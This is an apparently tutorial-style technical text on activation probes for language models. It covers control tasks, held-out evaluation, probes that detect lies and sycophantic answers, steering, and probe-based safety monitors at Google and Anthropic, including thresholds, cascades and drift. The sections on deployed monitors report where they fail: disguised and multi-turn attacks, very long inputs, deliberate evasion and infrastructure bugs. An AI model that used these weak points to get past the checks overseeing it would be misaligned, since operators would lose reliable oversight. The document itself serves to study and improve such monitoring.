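On ELMo's first layer, a linear head had a selectivity of 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points, while a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units had a selectivity of 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5. The larger head was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, and it could memorize nearly all of the random categories, so its success is much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. A much smaller hidden layer raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to limit overfitting, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

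For engagement, the thing to memorize is more likely to be the author than the word. Suppose the data comes from 100 blogs, and the labels compare every post with the same overall average. In half of the blogs 80% of posts succeed, and in the other half 20% do. A head that only recognizes the blog can reach 80% accuracy. Two kinds of control are useful here:

- Give each blog one random label and apply it to all its posts. If the head gets 75% of new posts from these blogs right, it can recognize blogs quite well.
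- Shuffle the real labels among the posts of each blog. Every blog keeps its success rate, but a post's text no longer predicts its own label. If the head gets 84% on the real labels and 79% on the shuffled ones, it has learned about 5 points' worth beyond the blog's success rate.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses heads to predict whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning will restore a correct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a head could do well just by detecting position. Shuffling the labels among activations at the same position lowered AUROC by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5 7B. All 50 heads in the main analysis had therefore learned something besides position.

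Later researchers raised several objections to control tasks. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that the control task differs from the real task in more than its randomness. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best model for the control task therefore memorizes each word's label and ignores context, which is undesirable for the real task.

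*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the head alone. The paper's prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only about 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. This probe would rank last by selectivity, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. Random labels still depend on the word, so activations can also help with the control task if they make the word easy to recognize.

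In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) propose measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. One way to do this is to train a head on the labels sent so far and use it to predict the next ones. A label to which the head gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so a label predicted at 0.5 takes 1 bit and one predicted at 0.9 takes 0.15. Suppose heads on two layers both end up giving every correct label a probability of 0.9, but one needs 100 labels to get there and the other needs 600. If both give the correct label a probability of 0.5 until then, sending 1,000 labels takes about 237 bits with the first layer and 661 with the second, even though the two heads have the same final accuracy.

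A control task also rules out only the shortcut it imitates. A head that has learned only the length of posts would do well on real engagement labels and badly on random labels for each blog, so its selectivity would be high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property.

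Control tasks can change conclusions about which layer best encodes a property. A linear head on ELMo's second layer was 96.6% accurate, slightly less than one on the first layer, but its selectivity was 31.4 instead of 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the head on the first layer may be more accurate only because that layer makes the word itself easier to recognize. Since early layers are closest to the word vectors, comparing layers by accuracy alone may overstate how well early layers encode any property that correlates with vocabulary.

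### Holding out authors, topics and periods

The most direct way to check whether the head relies on a shortcut is to test it on data where the shortcut no longer works. You can do this by keeping each group of posts entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, instead of splitting posts at random. With 100 blogs, you can train on 80 and test on the other 20. You can also split by topic, holding out every post about one television show, or by time, training on posts up to June and testing on later ones. If accuracy falls when you hold out blogs but not when you hold out topics, the head probably relied on recognizing blogs.

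Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained heads to tell vulnerable Python functions from their fixed versions, using four types of security flaw. Wiryadi then tested the heads on real flaws of other types, from software projects not used in training. Among 147 flaws that developers had fixed by changing a single function, the heads gave the vulnerable version a higher score than its fix in 61% to 67% of cases, depending on which of five base models they used. Guessing would give 50%.

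This paired comparison is like choosing among drafts for one post. Both versions come from the same project and do the same job, so recognizing the project doesn't help. A modest score here can still be useful. In the earlier example of ten candidates, an engagement head with a correlation of 0.3 produced a useful gain, although it would order only about 60% of pairs correctly.

Even with paired functions, the head could use length as a shortcut. Fixing a flaw often means adding a check, so the fixed function may tend to be longer. If it does, a head that associates short functions with flaws would rank more than half the pairs correctly. Ranking each pair by length alone would test whether this shortcut works.

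Wiryadi also asked the same base models whether each function was vulnerable. In 72% to 97% of cases, the model wrote the same answer for both versions. Comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" worked better, because these differ slightly between the versions even when the written answer is the same. The heads still had a higher success rate than every prompt in all five models, but when the model reasoned step by step before answering, their lead was statistically significant in only one.

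Other heads have done much worse on new data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports heads for detecting harmful requests that were over 98% accurate on texts like their training data but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on other collections, which left some close to zero. If a collection contains only harmful requests and all their scores fall just below the threshold, accuracy is zero, but the head might still rank those requests above harmless ones. It's therefore useful to also report AUROC on a test set with both classes.

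A head's score can fall on new data even if the head hasn't learned a shortcut, because the best possible score can fall too. Garg trained small transformers on a statistical task where the best possible score is known. On new data, the probes' R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best possible R² also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probes covered 78% of the gap before and 82% after, so their scores fell because the new data contained less information about the answer. The same could happen to an engagement head if Tumblr changed its ranking system and a post's success then depended more on luck.

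Another useful check is to train a new head on the new data. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) describes heads on Gemma 3 27B that learned three concepts, including high-stakes situations, from texts written by four other language models. Heads trained by cross-validation on the evaluation data reached an AUROC of 0.98 for each concept. The chosen layer therefore contained the information, and any lower score with synthetic text was due to the text. If a head trained on the new data also does badly, the problem is more likely to be the layer, the design of the head or the label.

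Input length can also differ between training and use, and heads trained on short inputs to Gemini failed on very long ones. People may deliberately try to evade a head, and testing on ordinary held-out data doesn't measure how often they can make it fail.

### Heads for truth and deception

Researchers have studied transfer most thoroughly with heads that detect false statements or lies. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained heads on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of true and false statements, covering definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A head trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But their AUROCs were only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert.

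A head trained on all the kinds together, including the sycophantic lies, did well on all of them. So one direction can separate truth from falsehood in every case tested, even though training on a single kind doesn't find it. But the combined head was tested only on kinds it had been trained on, so this result doesn't show that broad training would catch a new kind of lie. Ying and colleagues therefore recommend diverse training data but warn that it can never be guaranteed to cover everything.

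Even among simple factual statements, the choice of training statements affects how well a head transfers. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), heads trained on word definitions, which cover many topics, transferred better than heads trained on the locations of cities. Transfer also depends on the base model. The single-author study *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested correctness heads across three question sets without retraining them. In Llama, the heads kept 81% of their lead over always guessing the more common label, but in Gemma and Qwen they did worse on average than that baseline.

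*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) explains such failures by the angle between the heads' weights. Most pairs of heads trained on different tasks had a cosine below 0.5, and transfer succeeded only between heads whose weights were well aligned. Ying and colleagues argue that the ordinary cosine is misleading, because it counts directions in which the activations hardly vary. They use

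cos(A, B) = w(A)ᵀ Σ w(B) / √(w(A)ᵀ Σ w(A) · w(B)ᵀ Σ w(B)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This equals the correlation between the two heads' scores on the test texts.

Suppose one head has weights (1, 5) and the other (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine is −0.92, so they point in nearly opposite directions. But if the first entry of the activations has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 0.01 and the two are uncorrelated, the formula gives 3.75 / 4.25 = 0.88. The heads give similar scores because the entry on which their weights differ barely varies. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, the new measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is less surprising given that the measure is a correlation between scores, since a head that gives nearly the same scores as a good head must also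 be good.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that heads trained to detect deception picked up spurious correlations and gave false alarms on honest responses. A single improved head for all kinds of deception raised AUROC by 0.032, while picking the best head for each kind would have raised it by 0.108. The second figure is too optimistic for a real system because they chose these heads after seeing the results. They recommend defining the specific threat first, then training a head for it.

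Perfect transfer can be suspicious too. In *Rift* (2026), a head trained on lies about geography separated lies from honest answers about science and history with no ranking errors. *Rift* warns that the head may have learned the surface structure of the answers. Transfer from geography to science had an AUROC of at least 0.965 at every layer, which supports that worry. If even the earliest layers allow nearly perfect detection, the answers probably differ in some simple way. Testing on new topics in the same format can't show whether the head relies on the format.

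Garg compared older truth probes with classifiers that saw only the text. In some datasets, such as statements that one number is larger than another, word and letter sequences predicted truth almost perfectly. But a text-only classifier trained on those number statements was at chance on statements about Spanish translations (0.49), while the probes reached 0.97. Transfer to a new dataset is much stronger evidence that a head has learned the property when a text-only classifier fails on that dataset.

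### Do the middle layers transfer better?

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested transfer at every layer. They trained linear heads on the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." These heads were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards, so an ordinary sweep would have suggested that all later layers were equally good.

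They then tested the same heads on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." In layers 4 to 10, the AUROC was close to 0, so the heads ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. This is what would happen if the heads had learned to detect whether the city and country match, because a match makes a plain statement true but a negated one false. From the middle layers onwards, the heads worked on both plain and negated statements.

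This is good evidence that heads on middle layers transfer better than heads on early ones, and the reason fits the account that the model is still collecting context in early layers. It doesn't show that they transfer better than heads on late layers. At layer 25, a relative depth of 0.78, heads trained on plain statements still worked on negated statements and on pairs of statements joined by "and". Weights were also more similar between heads on different late layers than between heads on early layers, so the direction seems to stabilize by the late layers.

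The middle layers are too early for some properties. A head trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an AUROC of only about 0.65 at layer 12 when tested on other sums. At layer 25, a head trained on sums averaged 0.96 on the three kinds of factual statement. Even at that layer, heads trained on simpler statements failed on harder tasks, such as counting how many of five cities are in Germany, although a head trained on that counting task reached 0.82. Adding a question such as "Is the following correct?" before the statement also changed the directions, so the surrounding text should be the same in training and in use.

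The other evidence is weaker. Ying and colleagues chose layer 33 of 80, a depth of 0.41, for its performance across domains, but they tried only every fifth layer in that model. In *Rift*, transfer was best at intermediate depths, but it was so good at every depth that the difference hardly matters. In Odonnat and colleagues' experiments with damaged photographs, the best layers were earlier when the damage was worse, but those experiments used images rather than text. Overall, there is good reason not to trust an early layer because of its ordinary test score, but it is unclear whether middle or late layers are better.

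Anyone choosing a layer for their own property can compare layers on held-out groups. For engagement, that means training a head at each layer on some blogs and topics, validating on others, and picking the layer with the best validation score. Its ordinary test score may be a little lower than another layer's.

### Steering and ablation

The tests so far ask what the head has learned. *Steering* and *ablation* ask what happens to the base model when someone changes the direction the head found. If v is that direction, scaled to length 1, steering replaces an activation h with

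h + αv,

where α sets the strength, and ablation replaces it with

h − (v·h)v,

which removes everything along v. If steering towards "favourable" makes the model write favourable reviews, as with the sentiment unit in OpenAI's 2017 network, the direction affects what the model writes.

Many useful heads fail this test. Roy and colleagues steered seven models along the directions for right and wrong answers, at six strengths each. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected a wrong answer. The steering changed only one layer at one position, so a broader intervention might have worked. The models may also have lacked the information to answer most of the questions, in which case steering toward correctness could not supply it.

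Ying and colleagues found that the direction that best detected all kinds of falsehood was worse for steering than directions specific to one kind of truth. They measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Steering along the specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, multiplying the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93.

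A classifier head only has to predict the label, so it doesn't need to pass a steering test, which pushes activations along the head's direction and checks how the model's output changes. For example, the likes a joke gets depend on its readers, and a base model may represent many things about the joke without using them to predict the next token. A head that combines those things can predict likes very well even if steering along its direction produces nonsense. Steering matters more when someone wants to change the model's behaviour, or to claim that the model itself relies on the property.

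Steering can still help find shortcuts. Suppose we steer a bot towards high predicted engagement and its posts become funnier to raters who don't know which posts we steered. That suggests the head has learned something about humour. If the posts just get shorter, or all begin with "good morning", the head may be relying on length or the greeting, and we can test that next. If steering fails, we learn less, because we may have chosen the wrong strength or layer.

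Ablation can test whether an engagement head depends on length. One removes the directions that predict length from the activations, trains a new engagement head on what remains, and measures how much accuracy falls. Removing one direction may not be enough. Ying and colleagues found five mutually perpendicular directions that each predicted truth across all their domains, so a head that loses one can often use another. Before interpreting the result, it's worth checking that a newly trained head can no longer predict length from the altered activations.

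## Setting the threshold and running the head in a live system

A bot that chooses among ten drafts can publish the highest-scoring one, whatever its score. A head that screens requests to a language model has to decide on each request separately, so it needs a *threshold*, the score above which the system acts. The most detailed public example is the head that Kramár and colleagues built to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks.

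### Data for training, validation and testing

The head reads a single layer, halfway through the model. Neither the paper nor its appendices compare layers, so the study shows that a middle layer can be good enough for a product, but not that it is better than the others.

Kramár and colleagues split their texts into training, validation and test sets with no prompt in common, and chose the threshold on the validation set. The "security questions" in the table are harmless requests that look like attacks, such as asking how a famous data breach happened.

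| Texts | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests, short | yes | yes | yes |
| Ordinary requests, very long | no | no | yes |
| Security questions, single | yes | no | yes |
| Security questions, in conversations | yes | no | yes |
| Attacks, short | yes | yes | yes |
| Attacks, in conversations | yes | no | yes |
| Attacks, very long | no | no | yes |
| Attacks, deliberately disguised (two sets) | no | no | yes |

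The training set was small. A detailed breakdown lists 3,175 texts, made up of 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary requests and 41 conversations containing attacks. It lists no security questions, although the paper's overview says the training data included some.

The researchers deliberately made the sets differ. The ordinary requests in the validation set are unrelated to coding, while those in the test set are all about coding. The very long ordinary requests average more than 900,000 tokens, and each consists of a short request with whole code repositories added before or after it. A threshold that works on the test set therefore works despite a considerable distribution shift.

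### What the error weights mean

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. To choose a threshold, Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on security questions. The published test scores fit the formula

weighted error = (50A + 5M + 2S) / 57,

where A, M and S are the average error rates within the three groups. For the head they selected, A is about 0.97%, M is 16.5% and S is 9.1%. The formula gives 2.6%, and missed attacks account for more than half of it.

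The validation set had no security questions, so the weight of 2 affects the test score but not the choice of threshold. False alarms are weighted 10 times as heavily as missed attacks (50 to 5), so lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as it catches at least 10 more percentage points of attacks for each extra percentage point of false alarms.

These weights count a percentage point of false alarms ten times as heavily as a percentage point of missed attacks, but ordinary requests far outnumber attacks. If, for illustration, 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, then in a million requests one percentage point of false alarms is about 10,000 ordinary requests wrongly flagged, and 10 percentage points of missed attacks is 10 attacks. At that rate, the weights treat one missed attack as being as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

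An operator can also set the threshold by deciding how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the system should flag any request with a probability of harm above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. This works only if the head's probabilities are accurate for live traffic, which they usually aren't without a correction.

### Results

The heads in the table differ mainly in how they pool tokens. The language models were prompted to classify the request.

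| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short | False alarms, ordinary long | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe trained on long texts too | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 2.38% |
| Selected head | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
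| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.37% | 55.41% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 8.63% |

The methods differ most on long attacks. The percentages are consistent with the mean-pooled linear probe missing 229 of 231 texts and the selected head missing 7. Averaging over a long text dilutes the evidence from a harmful passage, as in the earlier example. Using the highest moving average avoids that, but it gave false alarms on 13.55% of the long ordinary requests.

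The selected head, trained only on short texts, uses learned attention within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest window score. An ordinary attention probe trained on long texts as well had a slightly lower error, but its training was 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory.

The head had a higher weighted error than Flash and Pro but a lower one than Flash Lite, and it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. Kramár and colleagues write that another of their designs, which had an error of 2.50%, outperforms all the language models, but in their own results Flash and Pro had lower errors, at 2.04% and 2.21%.

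The ranking of the models changes with the weight given to each type of error. In an earlier version of the analysis, which gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, the selected design had an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. One reason is that the researchers could adjust the head's threshold to suit the new weights, while the prompted models gave only a yes or a no. Whether a head beats a language model here depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept to catch one more attack.

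Several other things make these comparisons less certain:

- The error bars are wide, and they measure different things. For heads, they show how much the result would vary if the researchers trained another 100 copies from random starting points and again picked the best on validation data. For language models, they show the uncertainty from having a limited number of test texts.
- The linear probes may have been poorly trained. On a group of public datasets, the team's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while logistic regression in earlier work reached 0.944. Kramár and colleagues attribute this to training settings that suited larger heads. Better training probably wouldn't have rescued the mean on very long texts, though.
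- The selected head missed 26% of attacks spread over a conversation and 42% of those in one of the disguised sets. Flash missed 14% and 21%.

### Why most flags are wrong

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than correct flags. Let π be the share of requests that are harmful, r the share of harmful requests the head catches, and f the false-alarm rate. The share of flags that are correct, known as *precision*, is

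πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

On short texts, the selected head caught 91% of attacks and gave false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary requests. If 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, a million requests contain 100 attacks, and the head catches 91 of them. It also flags about 7,000 ordinary requests, so only about 1.3% of its flags are correct.

The table gives the precision for other assumed shares of harmful requests, with the same 91% caught.

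| Harmful requests | Precision if f = 0.7% | Precision if f = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 57% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12% | 65% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.3% | 15% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.13% | 1.8% |

Even with a stricter threshold, most flags can still be false alarms when harmful requests are rare. With the earlier weights, the same design had a false-alarm rate of 0.21% and caught 83% of short attacks. If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, its precision would be 3.8%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 11,000. A rate that low is hard to measure, because a test set of 33,000 harmless requests would produce only about three false alarms.

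AUROC barely reflects this problem. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of attacks caught against the false-alarm rate, and rates below 1% take up only a hundredth of the horizontal axis. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), an Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, puts the false-alarm rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%. Rates below 1% then take up half of the axis, so the score depends much more on the range where a live system would operate.

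The acceptable precision depends on what happens after a flag. If the system refuses flagged requests, a precision of 1.3% means refusing about 77 harmless requests for each attack it stops. If a flag only triggers a closer look, the same head can be very useful, because it would reduce a million requests to 7,090 while keeping 91 of the 100 attacks.

### Cascades

A *cascade* lets the head settle the clear cases and passes the rest to a more expensive classifier. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds. A request that scores below the lower one counts as harmless, and a request above the upper one counts as an attack. A prompted language model decides everything in between. The average cost per request is

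cost of the head + (share passed on × cost of the language model),

and since the head costs almost nothing, the share passed on determines nearly the whole bill.

We can choose the two thresholds by starting with every request assigned to the language model, then moving some to the head to save money. The safest requests to move are at the two ends of the head's ranking. If moving the 1,000 lowest-scoring requests would add one unit of weighted error and moving the 1,000 highest-scoring ones would add five, the lowest-scoring requests go first. Repeating this comparison gives the lowest error for each level of cost. Sometimes moving requests to the head reduces the error, because the head is right about some requests that the language model gets wrong.

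Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade passing about 8% of requests from the head to Flash had a lower weighted error than either the head or Flash alone. (An appendix gives the share as about 3%, apparently for the same cascade.) They also report that a cascade with Flash can have a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. If Flash cost the same for every request, using it on 8% of them would cost about one twelfth as much as using it on all of them, so the two results probably come from different thresholds.

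The saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Most of the cascades' error bars overlap, and the researchers plotted the results by trying many thresholds on the test data. They argue that this does little harm because they varied only one quantity, but picking the lowest point on a noisy curve still tends to overstate performance. At every level of cost, the head worked better with Flash than with the more expensive Pro.

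The first stage limits how many attacks the whole system can catch. If the head lets 20% of attacks through as harmless, the second stage never checks them. So it makes sense to set the lower threshold so that very few attacks fall below it, and to accept many false alarms at that stage.

### Anthropic's heads

Anthropic first used separate language models as classifiers and later adopted a similar arrangement. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier for users' prompts and another for the model's answers. Together they increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

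Cunningham, Peng and colleagues then tried to save money by reusing the base model's activations. They trained classifiers on about 70,000 invented prompts, half of which asked for help with biological weapons. The base model was the largest in a family of Claude 3 Sonnet models, and the smaller ones served as separate classifiers for comparison.

A linear probe with mean pooling did worse than even the smallest separate classifier, which needed 0.6% as much compute as the base model. With the highest moving average instead of the mean, the probe did somewhat better than a classifier that needed 2% as much compute as the base model. A copy of the base model's last layer, retrained to classify prompts, matched a separate classifier that needed 25% as much, although the copy added only one layer of computation. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement.

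The late layers still carried the information about this property, which matters when choosing a layer. In early experiments, the quality of linear probes stayed high right up until the final layer. The retrained last layer, which takes its input from the layer just before it, also succeeded. Cheng and colleagues found much the same for sentiment and toxicity, where accuracy declined only a little after its peak.

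*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that reads the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, joined end to end, so no layer has to be chosen. About 1.4% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded against the probe that used all the layers, and every version with fewer layers did worse. This suggests that different layers hold complementary information about harm, and that a team with enough training data can use them all. The comparison varied the number of layers, so it doesn't show which depths contributed most. In the running example, such a head needs 131,072 multiplications per token, which is less than 0.002% of the base model's computation.

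This head also has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it, although each training label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. If training penalizes the head for giving that beginning a low score, the head learns to be suspicious of harmless text. The researchers therefore average the scores over 16 tokens at a time and weight the loss for each average z(t) by

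w(t) = e^(z(t)/τ) / (e^(z(1)/τ) + e^(z(2)/τ) + …),

with τ set to 1. Suppose an exchange has three such averages, −3, −3 and 2.

| True label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with these weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.07 | 0.17 |
| Harmless | 0.74 | 2.10 |

If the exchange is harmful, the two low scores add almost nothing to the penalty because the other score is high. If it is harmless, the high score causes nearly all of the penalty. This matches the live system, where one high score is enough to trigger action.

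Running such a head during generation takes very little memory. A moving average requires one stored number. Kramár and colleagues show that an attention probe can also work token by token, with two stored numbers for each pair of q and v. One is the weighted average so far, A, and the other is the total weight so far, Z. When a token arrives with attention score s and value u, the update is

Z ← Z + e^s, then A ← A + (e^s / Z)(u − A).

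The system can then discard the token's activation. (In practice it stores the logarithm of Z, which could otherwise become too large.)

### What the 2026 cascade costs

In the version for live traffic, a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 monitors every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the exchange. The final score is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier. Averaging helps because the two make different mistakes. On a set of attacks, the scores of the probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers.

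Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested this system on real traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring live traffic without acting on the scores. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at most 20% of the flagged exchanges could be harmful.

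The extra computation was 3.5% of what the earlier pair of classifiers needed. An intermediate version, which used a small language model as its first stage, needed 27.8%. That first stage accounted for 77% of the intermediate version's computation because it had to process all the traffic. Replacing it with a probe leaves about 6.4%. The share of traffic passed on also fell from about 10% to 5.5%, which brings the figure to 3.5%. Anthropic puts the total at about 1% of the computation needed to run the model.

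The refusal rate improved less than it first appears. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own rebuild of the earlier system had a rate of only 0.073%. The intermediate cascade had an even lower rate, 0.036%. They also mention that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

The studies used different harms, test sets and measures of error, so their results can't rank the designs. The table compares what they built.

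| | Gemini, 2026 | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers read | One, halfway through | One | All |
| Head | Attention within windows | Linear, or a retrained last layer | Linear |
| Text examined | Requests | Requests | Requests and answers |
| Main result for the head | 2.64% weighted error | Matches a classifier 2% of the base model's size | Nearly matches a classifier based on Haiku 4.5 |
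| Saving from a cascade | About 50 times cheaper than Flash | Over 10 times cheaper than the largest model | About 40 times cheaper than one separate classifier |

### Later deployments

Anthropic seems to have kept using heads of this kind through 2026. *Section 3*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes probe classifiers that monitor three categories of cybersecurity use. According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, a probe screens all of Claude Opus 5's traffic and passes flagged conversations to a language-model classifier. Neither account includes error rates or the layers the probes read.

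Anthropic has explained how it thinks about the threshold for Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, but hasn't said whether they are probes. It deliberately blocks some requests that it would prefer to allow, and calls this the "safety margin". A wider margin catches more harmful requests but also causes more false alarms, and Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Setting the margin is the same decision as choosing error weights, though Anthropic's explanation gives no numbers.

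### Keeping the head accurate

A head's probabilities are only right for traffic like its training data. Suppose half of the training texts are harmful, as in the 2025 Anthropic study, and the head gives a live request a probability of 99%. Those are odds of 99 to 1. If only the share of harmful texts differs between training and use, the correction is

live odds = head's odds × (odds of harm in live traffic / odds of harm in training).

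Suppose a head trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests gives a request a 99% chance of being harmful. If only 1 in 10,000 live requests is harmful, the live odds are 99 × (1/9,999), or about 1 to 101, so the request has about a 1% chance of being harmful. Scores need this correction before they are used as probabilities, but it doesn't change the ranking of requests, so a threshold chosen from false-alarm rates doesn't need it.

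A common way to choose a threshold is to score a large sample of harmless texts and find the score that only a fixed share of them, such as 0.1%, exceeds. In a sample of 10,000 texts, only ten would score above that threshold, so the true share of harmless texts above it could easily be a third higher or lower. With 100,000 texts, the uncertainty falls to about a tenth.

The sample also has to resemble live traffic. For two systems built from separate classifiers, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set thresholds that would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. On Anthropic's traffic, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. The refusal rate could also change over time on a single service. If many new users start asking for help with network administration, harmless requests will look more like attacks and the false-alarm rate will rise, even though the head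 hasn't changed.

Counting flags is a fairly good way to detect this kind of drift, but a poor way to detect changes in the number of attacks. In the example with 7,090 flags per million requests, an increase in the false-alarm rate from 0.7% to 0.8% would add 1,000 flags. If the number of attacks doubled, the head would produce only 91 more flags, an increase of 1.3%, which would be easy to miss.

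Missed attacks are even harder to count. In the same example, 9 attacks are among about 993,000 unflagged requests, so a reviewer sampling at random would have to read about 110,000 requests to find one. Checking requests that scored just below the threshold is more efficient, though it won't find attacks that the head scores very low. Running a second classifier on a small random sample can help with those, as can regularly retesting the head on a fixed set of known attacks.

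Replacing the base model requires a new head, as it did each time nostalgebraist upgraded the Tumblr bot. Fine-tuning the existing model also requires one, because it changes the activations too. Developers run the old labelled texts through the new model, train the head, choose a new threshold and test the result in a shadow deployment. The old threshold shouldn't be reused, since the new head's scores may be on a different scale. A separate classifier that takes only the text as input can stay as it is, so an operator could send more traffic to it until the new head has passed its tests.

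In the running example, storing one layer's activations for a 900,000-token request takes about 7.4 gigabytes, and storing all 32 layers' activations takes about 236. Kramár and colleagues, who use one layer, recommend saving activations to disk so that they can try many heads quickly. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, who use every layer, found it faster to recompute the activations each time.

Mistakes in the surrounding software can matter as much as the head. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that bugs in their infrastructure could let harmful requests through, and recommend testing the system end to end. One simple check is to run the same texts through the training code and the live system and compare the scores. If the live system reads the wrong layer or leaves out a normalization step, the scores will differ.

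Some changes to what a classifier allows require new labels. Anthropic reports that the safeguards on Claude Opus 5 match those on Fable 5, except that Opus 5's allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. To allow only these additional requests, a developer has to relabel the training texts that involve them and retrain the head. Raising the threshold instead would also let through more requests of every other kind.
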